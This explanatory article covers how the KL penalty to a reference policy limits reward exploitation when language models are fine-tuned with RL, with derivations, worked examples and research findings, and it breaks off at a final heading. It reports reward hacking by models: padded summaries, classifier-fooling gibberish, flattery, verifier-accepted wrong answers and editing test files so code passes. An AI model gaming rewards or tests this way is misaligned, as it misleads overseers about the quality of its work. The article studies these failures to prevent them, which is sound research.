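# What the KL penalty to a reference policy does to prevent reward exploitation

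## The training objective and its two limits on change

A large language model first learns to predict text, then is trained further to make its answers useful. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimization algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score only approximates what the designers want. Under enough optimization, it tends to stop tracking that goal, and the model can end up producing bad text that scores very well. A common precaution is to subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from a fixed earlier version of the model. This movement is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Researchers explain the penalty's effect in several ways that do not fully agree,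 and many recent training recipes omit it.

### Policy, proxy reward and true reward

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called the policy. Here the policy is a language model, which assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model, usually as it was when reinforcement learning began.

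The true reward is the quality the designers want, such as a summary's faithfulness to its article. Measuring it takes human judgment, which is slow and expensive. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on two million sampled responses but had at most 60,000 human labels. So training maximizes a proxy reward instead, a score that a machine can compute for any response. The score may come from a reward model, a verifier or a judge model.

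A reward model is a neural network fitted to human choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe, in which developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against that reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed people about 65,000 pairs of summaries, each pair drawn from the same Reddit post. They fitted a network so that the difference between two summaries' scores predicts the log odds that a person prefers one to the other. The resulting reward models generally agreed with people. When people edited a summary to improve it, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the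 time. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model's figure fell to 62.6%, against 76.4% for people. With a length bias like this one, training can raise the score by making summaries longer.

A verifier is a program that checks a response, for instance by comparing the final answer to a math problem with the known answer or by running generated code against tests. It doesn't estimate human preferences, so it can't misjudge them, but it covers only what it checks, and faulty code can still pass if the tests are incomplete. A judge model is a language model that grades responses according to written instructions. It can grade responses that no program can check, but its errors are more like a reward model's than a verifier's.

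### The penalized objective

With the penalty included, training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the proxy reward, and the expectation averages over prompts and over responses that the policy itself writes. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of distance: a larger value holds the policy closer to the reference. For a single prompt the divergence is

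$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference's, taken over responses drawn from the policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

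A prompt might have only two possible responses, a plain answer and a flattering one. The reference policy gives the plain answer with probability 0.9 and the flattering one with probability 0.1. The proxy reward is 0 for the plain answer and 1 for the flattering one, although the flattery adds nothing of value. If training moves the policy to a probability of 0.5 for each, its KL divergence from the reference is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. The table gives the objective for this policy and three others.

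| Probability of plain / flattering answer | KL from the reference (nats) | Average proxy reward | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 (no change) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| 0 / 1 | 2.30 | 1 | 0.77 | −1.30 |

Dropping the rare response altogether costs 0.11 nats, while switching to it altogether costs 2.30. This asymmetry comes from averaging over the policy's own responses: the penalty falls on text that the policy writes often and the reference would rarely write. Had the reference given the flattering answer one chance in a thousand, the full switch would have cost 6.9 nats, and at probability zero the cost would be infinite. The coefficient matters just as much. At β = 1 the best policy of all gives the flattering answer about 23%. At β = 0.1 it gives it more than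 99.9%, so a penalty that is formally present may restrain almost nothing. (These optima come from a closed formula, which belongs to the Bayesian reading of the penalty.)

The log-ratios of a response's tokens add up, and real responses are long. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 nats when they trained GPT-2 to write cheerful 24-token continuations of stories, which is about 0.4 nats per token. At 10 nats, the policy gives its own continuations some 22,000 times the probability that the reference gives them, as a geometric average. Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so trainers estimate the divergence from samples, and the choice of estimator also affects training. The simplest way to apply the penalty is to subtract $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score of each sampled response and optimize the result with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

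### Distance from the reference and change from the old policy

The KL penalty limits the policy's total distance from a fixed reference, the model it started from. The reference stays the same throughout training unless the trainers deliberately replace it. The penalty grows in proportion to the KL divergence between the two models, however slowly the policy moved away. The limit is soft, because a large enough gain in proxy reward can outweigh the penalty for any finite divergence.

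Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch of responses, while the KL penalty limits its distance from the reference. People often confuse the two, partly because some algorithms also use KL divergence to measure change between successive policies. Clipping is part of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that both OpenAI teams used. PPO collects a batch of responses and takes several gradient steps on it. The policy that generated the batch is called the old policy, and its responses are a reliable guide only for policies that would generate similar ones. PPO therefore removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio from its value under the old policy. With each new batch, the policy that generated it becomes the old policy, and the limit is measured from there. The story-continuation runs of Ziegler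 and colleagues used two million responses in batches of 1,024, so they had nearly 2,000 successive old policies but only one reference. Many small permitted steps can take the policy very far from where it started, and clipping alone does not penalize that total change.

### Reward exploitation and over-optimization

Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it. Over-optimization is the stage of training when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Exploitation can start before this stage. For example, a policy may pad its answers under a reward model that favors longer ones, while other changes still make those answers better overall.

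To study over-optimization, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers against one early reward model, varied β to get lighter and heavier optimization, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores ran opposite to people's judgments. The published samples come from a policy at a KL divergence of 250, for summaries meant to stay under 48 tokens. One describes a man who would like to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate and a secretive girlfriend follow nearly the same pattern, with the same misspellings and the same closing plea for help. They keep the gist of each post, which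 is presumably part of why the scores stayed high. The researchers attributed the failure to the reward model's limited capacity and to its training on few comparisons, from a narrow range of summaries. Text like this lay well outside that range.

### Where the penalty came from

The penalty predates its use on large language models. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs to write melodies, then used reinforcement learning to impose rules from a composition textbook. Earlier methods in the same branch of control theory had penalized distance from the previous iteration's policy or from a uniform distribution, but Jaques and Gu's team penalized distance from a frozen copy of the pretrained network. They combined the reward with this penalty because hand-written rewards are incomplete and training on data alone had produced wandering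 tunes that repeated notes. With the penalty in place, the share of notes in overlong repetitions fell from 63% to almost nothing, and listeners preferred the new melodies to the original network's. A network trained on the rules alone drifted until the original network gave its notes a typical probability of 0.026, which is chance level with 38 options. In a second test, on strings that encode molecules, training could exploit the reward by producing long chains of carbon atoms, so the researchers also modified the reward.

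Three years later, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to chatbots. The rewards included signs of user enjoyment and a bonus for asking questions. Without the penalty, the bot asked a question at every turn and filled each reply to the 30-token maximum with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With it, the bots wrote plausible, cheerful sentences, and the best of them scored 14.7 on the sum of five seven-point ratings, against 11.9 for the unpenalized baseline. The paper argued that nobody knows the true reward of a conversation, so pure maximization may well make conversations worse. It also split the penalty into a $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ term, which favours realistic text, and a $-\log \pi$ term, which favours variety.

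Preventing reward exploitation may explain only part of that result. The bots learned from a fixed log of past chats, where value estimates for unfamiliar wording run too high, and the penalty also curbs that error. Compared with the pretrained model before any reinforcement learning, the penalized bots drew more of the rewarded reactions from users but no better quality ratings, so the penalty kept a poor proxy from doing harm without making it useful.

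Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to a pretrained transformer, with a reward model trained on human choices. They used it to keep the output varied and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In the story task, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labelers judged only style. When trained against an automatic sentiment classifier without the penalty, the policy continued quite different story openings with the same string of gibberish ("These These These sound flowed instantly"), which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety also produced gibberish, so the penalty must do more than keep the output varied.

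An accident in the same project shows the other limit. A coding error flipped the sign of the reward overnight, while training still pulled the model towards natural language. The model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which labelers had been told to rate lowest. Staying close to the reference kept the English fluent but did not keep the content acceptable.

Stiennon and colleagues kept two of these reasons: preserving variety and keeping outputs close to those the reward model had seen in training. The second reason assumes that the proxy was fitted to samples from near the reference policy. This is true of a reward model but not of a verifier, which has no training samples, and much of the present disagreement over the KL penalty stems from this difference.

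### Three explanations and a doubt

The reference policy can be treated as a Bayesian prior about what good text looks like, and the reward as evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the penalty makes training an update of that prior, whereas maximizing reward alone would collapse the policy onto the top-scoring responses.

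As a trust region, the penalty keeps the policy in the neighbourhood where the proxy's scores are still accurate.

During training, the proxy and true rewards rise together at first, but then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. The KL penalty slows or stops the policy's movement away from the reference policy before much of the true reward is lost.

The sceptical view is that training can do without the KL penalty, at least when a verifier supplies the reward. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the recipes for GLM-5 and recent Kimi models, two Chinese model families, have no KL penalty. Lambert argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization, and that the drift now worth controlling is from the policy that generated the samples rather than the reference policy.

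## The KL term as a Bayesian prior

A policy that maximizes only average reward gives just the top-scoring response to each prompt, even if the reward is perfect, because any probability it puts on a lower-scoring response reduces the average. If several responses tie for the top score, the policy can divide its probability among them in any way. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they start from it when they argue that the KL penalty turns reinforcement learning into Bayesian inference.

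They distinguish collapse from reward exploitation and from poor exploration. Even if the reward captured human preferences over every possible story, the optimal policy would answer every request for a story with the same one, which few people would want from a language model. Trying more responses during training wouldn't help, because the objective favors the single best text. Researchers had already seen models partially collapse, losing fluency and variety, in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation.

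Korbak and colleagues partly accept the objection that someone who wants a translation needs only one good translation. But they reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often worse than one chosen by comparing many samples.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces collapse to the reward-maximizing objective, but treats the KL penalty as a way to counteract collapse that trainers must tune carefully. It instead proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that an outcome earns less per occurrence as it becomes more common. The KL penalty is then needed only to keep the policy near its reference, not to prevent collapse.

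### From penalized reward to a posterior

The policy that maximizes the penalized objective has a closed form, which takes only a rearrangement to find. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The reward $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log \exp(r(y)/\beta)$, so both sums fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

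This would be a KL divergence, multiplied by $-\beta$, if the values in the denominator added up to 1 over all responses. They generally don't, so let $Z$ be their sum and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}$$

Now $\pi^*$ is a proper probability distribution, and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right)$$

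$Z$ depends on the reference, the reward and $\beta$, but not on the policy. Training can therefore raise the objective only by reducing the divergence in the last equation, which measures how far the policy is from its target $\pi^*$. This divergence is zero only when the two match, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof. The KL penalty is a separate term that measures how far the policy has moved from the reference.

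*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using calculus. Setting the derivative to zero shows that $r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ has the same value for every response at the optimum. If one response had a higher value than another, shifting a little probability from the lower one to the higher one would improve the objective.

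The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result to sum to 1. The reference policy is the prior, $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ is the likelihood, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

Korbak and colleagues treat the reward as a literal likelihood by introducing an event, "this response is optimal", and giving it probability $\exp(r(y))$. This requires rewards of zero or less, but any reward with an upper limit can meet that requirement after subtracting a constant, which cancels out in $Z$. For instance, if the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior at $\beta = 1$ is the reference's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A lower $\beta$ makes the same score count as stronger evidence.

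A neural network can't represent every distribution, so training approximates the posterior with the closest policy the network can represent, which is called variational inference. At $\beta = 1$, the penalized objective is the quantity that variational inference usually maximizes, a lower bound on the log probability of the evidence.

The derivation explains why the penalty uses the log-ratio of policy to reference rather than another measure of distance. The original paper treated the penalty as something trainers could include in the reward. The doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) adds that the result is no longer a standard reward. It contains the term $-\beta\log\pi(y)$, so the reward for a response falls as the policy makes that response more probable, whereas an ordinary reward does not depend on the policy.

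### What the prior does to an exploit

Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer with probability 0.5, a weak answer with probability 0.499 and an exploit with probability 0.001. The proxy reward is 1 for the good answer, 0 for the weak one and 3 for the exploit. The true rewards are 1, 0 and −1.

At $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by $e^1$, $e^0$ and $e^3$, or about 2.7, 1 and 20. The products are 1.359, 0.499 and 0.020, which add up to 1.878. Dividing each product by this sum gives the second row of the table.

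| β | Good | Weak | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 72.4% | 26.6% | 1.1% | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 80.4% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 38.4% | 1.4% | 60.3% | 2.19 | −0.22 | 3.71 |
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 3.00 | −1.00 | 6.91 |

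As $\beta$ decreases, true reward rises from 0.50 to a peak of about 0.76 near $\beta = 0.65$, then falls below zero. Every row is the exact optimum for its $\beta$, so the bad result at $\beta = 0.3$ is the correct posterior for someone who believes the proxy reward that strongly, rather than a failure of training.

The reference favors the good answer over the exploit by 500 to 1, but the exploit's proxy reward is 2 points higher, which multiplies its odds by $\exp(2/\beta)$. That factor is 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ and 786 at $\beta = 0.3$, and the exploit becomes more likely than the good answer when $\beta$ falls below about 0.32. If the reference had given the exploit a probability of one in a billion, the exploit would still be hundreds of thousands of times less likely than the good answer at $\beta = 0.3$. The prior therefore protects against an exploit to the extent that the reference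 rarely produces it, regardless of how bad the exploit is.

Korbak's thesis argues that this protection is worth having because designers can never be certain that they have the right reward function. Human preferences are hard to write down, and a capable agent may find unexpected ways to score well. Text written by people contains much implicit information about what they want, so an agent that stays close to it might reason in terms people understand and avoid acts that no person would consider. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) take up the same idea in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They count both prompting and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as ways to condition a predictive model of the world, though they are unsure that this description fits models trained on human feedback.

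The Bayesian argument is strong for exploits that are unlike human writing, such as gibberish that fools a classifier. It is much weaker for flattery, padding and confident error, which are common in human writing and so start with a high prior. It also requires a reference policy that reliably assigns a low probability to bad actions, and a reference policy that is uncertain about unfamiliar situations may not do so.

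### Choosing a target and reaching it

On the Bayesian view, designers first choose a target distribution and then a method for approximating it. Training can therefore fail because the target is bad or because the method approximates it poorly. In the three-response example, all of the harm comes from the target.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to sample from approximately the same posterior that KL-regularized reinforcement learning targets, without changing the language model. The method runs several copies of an agent in parallel and uses a small trained network to predict which attempts will earn high rewards. At intervals, it drops weak attempts and duplicates promising ones. On three test environments, the method beat prompting. With enough computation at run time, it also beat agents trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO),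 a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework here. They argue that maximizing reward without the KL term makes text degenerate, while methods outside reinforcement learning that minimize divergence from a target distribution work well. They infer that the standard recipe succeeds because it moves the model towards such a target. But their evidence concerns fluency and variety, and doesn't show that the target is safe when the proxy reward is wrong.

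A hard constraint can define the target distribution in place of a graded reward. To stop a chatbot from swearing, designers could take the reference distribution, set the probability of every response with a curse word to zero, and rescale the rest. The remaining responses would keep their relative probabilities, so the chatbot would otherwise speak as before. Sampling from the reference policy and redrawing whenever a response contains a curse word gives the same distribution.

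### A pass/fail verifier as a filter

With a verifier that gives 1 to accepted responses and 0 to rejected ones, the optimum is close to this kind of filter. The formula multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}/Z$, and that of every rejected response by $1/Z$. For two accepted responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ the factors cancel:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

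At every $\beta$ above zero, exploits make up the same share of accepted responses under the optimal policy as under the reference. If one in five is an exploit under the reference, one in five is under the optimal policy too. The three-response example came out differently because its exploit scored higher than the good answer, which can't happen when every accepted response scores 1.

Exploits can still become much more common among all responses. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer 20% of the time, an accepted exploit 5% of the time and a rejected answer 75% of the time. The optimal policy produces exploits 9.5% of the time at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, it produces exploits 20% of the time and correct answers 80% of the time. Exploits are then four times as common as under the reference policy, although the ratio of correct answers to exploits is still 4 to 1.

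As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference conditioned on acceptance. Dymetman shows that, of all the policies whose outputs the verifier always accepts, this one is closest to the reference. Its KL divergence from the reference is $-\ln A$, where $A$ is the reference's pass rate, or 1.4 nats in the example above. Without a penalty, this policy is tied with one that repeats a single exploit forever, because both earn an average reward of 1. In theory, even a very small penalty breaks the tie in favor of the policy closer to the reference.

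By the same formula, the effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the reference model's pass rate. To reach a 90% pass rate, $\beta$ must be about 0.23 if the reference passes 10% of the time and about 0.46 if it passes half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target pass rate and calculating $\beta$ from it.

Some verifiers make random errors, accepting correct answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. These rates are also the average rewards, so the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by $\exp((t-f)/\beta)$. If the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, the optimal policy shifts towards wrong answers, but for any $\beta$ above zero it never gives only wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same pattern when it models training over time. Without a penalty, the share of bad answers goes to zero or one. With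 any penalty, it settles at a stable value in between, though nearly all answers can still be bad if the penalty is very weak.

The optimum keeps the reference's proportions among accepted answers, including any imbalances. If the reference favors one accepted answer over another by 50 to 1, so does the optimum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that under common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal verifiable rewards, the target distribution is concentrated. A policy that reaches the optimum exactly could then lose much of its variety, which weakens the claim that the penalty cures collapse.

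### Whether training follows the formula

Gradient-based training may not find the optimal policy that the closed form describes. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy model of 27 three-token sequences, where the verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it can't represent the filtered reference. At $\beta = 0.2$, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on just one of them. Other policies of the same limited kind came much closer to the filtered reference, but they passed the verifier less often, and the pass rate dominates the objective when $\beta$ is small. A more flexible policy that could represent the target also collapsed when training started from the reference at a small $\beta$. Starting from a policy already trained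 at a moderate $\beta$ reduced the collapse considerably.

In the workshop paper *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested directly whether a trained policy inherits its exploits. They used 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, with the 100 two-digit strings as possible answers. The policy was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the exact probability of every answer at each step. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one designated wrong answer, such as 97. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from 1 to all 64. Each problem still had exactly one accepted wrong answer, so the verifier's error rate stayed constant.

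Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the correct answer 44% of the time, and wrong answers made up 12.8% of its accepted responses, averaged over problems. Under the filter result, that share should stay the same, but it changed when the model was trained without a KL penalty. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5% and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share rose to an average of 16.0% and accuracy averaged 84.0%.

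The 16.0% figure averages ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, and the median run ended at 11%, below the starting level, so the figure alone doesn't show that training amplified the exploit. But at three times the learning rate, the exploit's share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. It rose by a similar amount under GRPO. At still higher learning rates, even exploits that worked on a single problem became more common. Whether training amplifies an exploit therefore depends on the learning rate, but at every learning rate where training converged, exploits ended up more common when they worked on more problems.

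The filter formula treats each prompt separately, while a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. When training rewards 97 on one problem, it also makes 97 more likely on others. Training on problems where 97 earns no reward makes it less likely across all problems. Sharing parameters therefore reinforces a wrong answer that earns reward on most problems and suppresses one that earns reward on few.

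To check this explanation, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, all starting from the same checkpoint. The effect of sharing a wrong answer across problems disappeared, and the copies kept a true accuracy of 95.9% when all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer. But they didn't follow the filter formula either, since the share of wrong answers fell by 9 points. Even with a single prompt, ordinary gradient training tends to favor whichever accepted answer is already more probable, so unpenalized training departs from inheritance for at least two reasons.

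In the same study, adding a KL penalty had the effect the formula predicts, but made the result worse. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.3 removed the drift away from exploits and returned the share of wrong answers to its starting level. True accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Most of this loss comes from exploits inherited from the reference, since even a perfect filter with the same mix of accepted answers would reach only about 87%. The rest comes from rejected answers that the policy still gives at this $\beta$. The penalty holds the policy to the reference's mix of right and wrong accepted answers, so it helps only if unpenalized training would produce a worse mix.

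The effect of repairing a verifier can depend on more than the number of errors removed. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that eliminated the same number of errors. One removed a single wrong answer that the verifier accepted on all 64 problems, and the other removed 64 different wrong answers, each accepted on one problem. At the higher learning rate, removing the shared answer left true accuracy 38 points higher, but the verifier's scores stayed high in both cases and did not reveal the difference.

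Li and colleagues suggest that this may reconcile conflicting results from larger models. Chuyifei Zhang found that models trained on test suites with task-specific leaks mostly inherited their faulty programs. Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues found that training amplified an exploit that works on every task, editing the test file. Li and colleagues haven't tested their explanation on those models. They planted the exploits in their own policy during earlier training, so it never had to discover one. Their task also has two-digit answers, so a shared error can only be an identical string, whereas in a large model it might be a shared way of cheating, with different text each time.

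### What the Bayesian account leaves open

Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary. They take the reward model as given, although they acknowledge that policies can exploit flaws in reward models and that the people who label the training data may not represent everyone else. They also note that the network may be unable to represent the posterior, a problem Dymetman later illustrated with a toy model.

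Korbak and colleagues' account also doesn't explain why average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference, a pattern that Yuntao Bai and colleagues found in real training runs in 2022. It also gives little help with choosing $\beta$. In Bayesian terms, $\beta$ sets how strongly to trust the reward as evidence, but designers have to decide how much trust a particular reward model deserves before they can use the formula.

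## The KL term as a trust region

Another reason to stay close to a particular policy is that conclusions drawn from data hold only near the policy that produced the data. Researchers developed this trust-region explanation for simulated robots and video games, where training started from scratch, without a reference policy. The original version limits change from the old policy, so extending it to the reference policy takes a further argument.

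### Why an update is reliable only near the old policy

A reinforcement learning algorithm has to predict how a changed policy would perform, using data that the unchanged policy gathered. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) derives an upper limit on the error in this prediction and introduces an algorithm known as TRPO. The paper describes training in terms of states and actions. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and an action is the next token. The advantage of a token is how much higher the expected reward is after that token than the old policy's average from the same state.

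The new policy's expected reward equals the old policy's plus the sum of these advantages over the states and tokens that the new policy reaches. But the batch contains only states that the old policy reached. TRPO therefore maximizes an estimate, $L$, which uses the new policy's token probabilities but keeps the old policy's states. For example, if an update makes a model open its answers with a joke, the model will often reach states that the batch barely covers, and $L$ does not account for this change in states.

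At the old policy, $L$ has the same value and slope as the actual expected reward, $\eta$. A small enough step that raises $L$ therefore also raises $\eta$, but the matching slopes leave open how small the step must be. The main theorem of the TRPO paper puts a limit on the error:

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\right), \qquad C = \frac{4 A_{\max}\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

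Here $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute value, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward after an update is at least the estimate minus a penalty that grows with the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state. When the two policies are the same, the penalty is zero and the right-hand side equals the actual reward. An update that maximizes the right-hand side therefore can't lower the reward, as long as the advantages are exact.

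With a typical discount factor of 0.99, $C$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so a penalty this large would permit only tiny steps. TRPO instead maximizes $L$ under a fixed limit on the KL divergence, averaged over states because checking every state is impractical. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) calls the set of policies within such a limit the trust region, and proves that limiting the average divergence also bounds how much worse an update can make the policy.

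The original constant becomes infinite without a discount, and language models usually train without one. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for responses of at most $T$ tokens that receive a single reward at the end. Its penalty is $2\xi T(T-1)D^2$, where $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward and $D$ is the largest share of probability that the update moves between tokens in any state. For 1,000-token responses with rewards up to 1, keeping this penalty below 0.01 limits each update to moving about 0.007% of the probability in any state. Practical limits allow shifts more than a thousand times larger, so the theorem motivates these algorithms, but its guarantee does not cover real training runs.

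### PPO's two substitutes

TRPO's constraint is awkward to compute for large networks. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with two simpler methods. One penalizes KL divergence from the old policy and adjusts the penalty's weight after each update. The weight halves if the measured divergence is less than two-thirds of a target and doubles if it is more than one and a half times the target.

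The other method is clipping, which became the standard. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one and $A$ the token's estimated advantage. The token contributes

$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

to the objective. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. The table follows a token to which the old policy gave a probability of 0.10.

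| New probability | Ratio | Contribution if the advantage is +1 | Contribution if the advantage is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −1.5 |

When the advantage is positive, raising the token's probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further to 0.15 adds nothing. When the advantage is negative, lowering the probability to 0.08 improves the objective, but lowering it further to 0.05 adds nothing. The minimum in the formula matters when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. If a token with a negative advantage has risen to 0.15, the objective includes the full loss of 1.5, so the gradient still pushes its probability back down.

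Schulman and colleagues compared these methods on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. With no limit on policy change, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. The networks were tiny, and none of the limits were measured against a pretrained reference policy.

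Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove in *KLip-PPO* that a KL penalty towards the old policy can reproduce the clipped objective's gradient exactly, if the penalty's weight varies from sample to sample. That weight jumps at the edge of the clip range.

Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio past the edge of the clip range, but as *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) points out, it does not strictly bound the ratio. Once a token's ratio passes the edge, the token stops contributing to the gradient, so clipping does not pull the ratio back. Updates for other tokens can move it further because all tokens share the same parameters. Clipping also cannot limit the size of the first gradient step on a batch, because every ratio is normally 1 at that point.

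The ratio is also a rough measure of how much a policy has changed. Qi and colleagues compare a rare token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with a common one that falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The rare token's ratio is 100, far outside the clip range, though only about 1% of the probability has moved. The change in the common token moves 19% of the probability, but its ratio of 0.81 is just inside the range.

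### How small steps add up

Clipping limits each update relative to the policy that generated the current batch, so changes can compound across batches. With a clip range of 0.2, a token's probability can nominally rise by a factor of 1.2 per round, which compounds to more than 10 after 13 rounds and $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100, after 50. A token that started with a probability of one in 10,000 could reach 0.91 without leaving the clip range in any round. Few tokens have a positive advantage in every round, but a token that is part of a reliable exploit may continue to have one until the exploit is common.

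For small parameter changes, KL divergence grows approximately with the square of the change, so it can build up faster than the number of steps. Ten equal steps in the same direction, each with a divergence of 0.001 nats, end about 0.1 nats from the start, rather than the 0.01 nats you would get by adding the steps. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses this quadratic approximation to analyze training.

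### Which policy the argument protects

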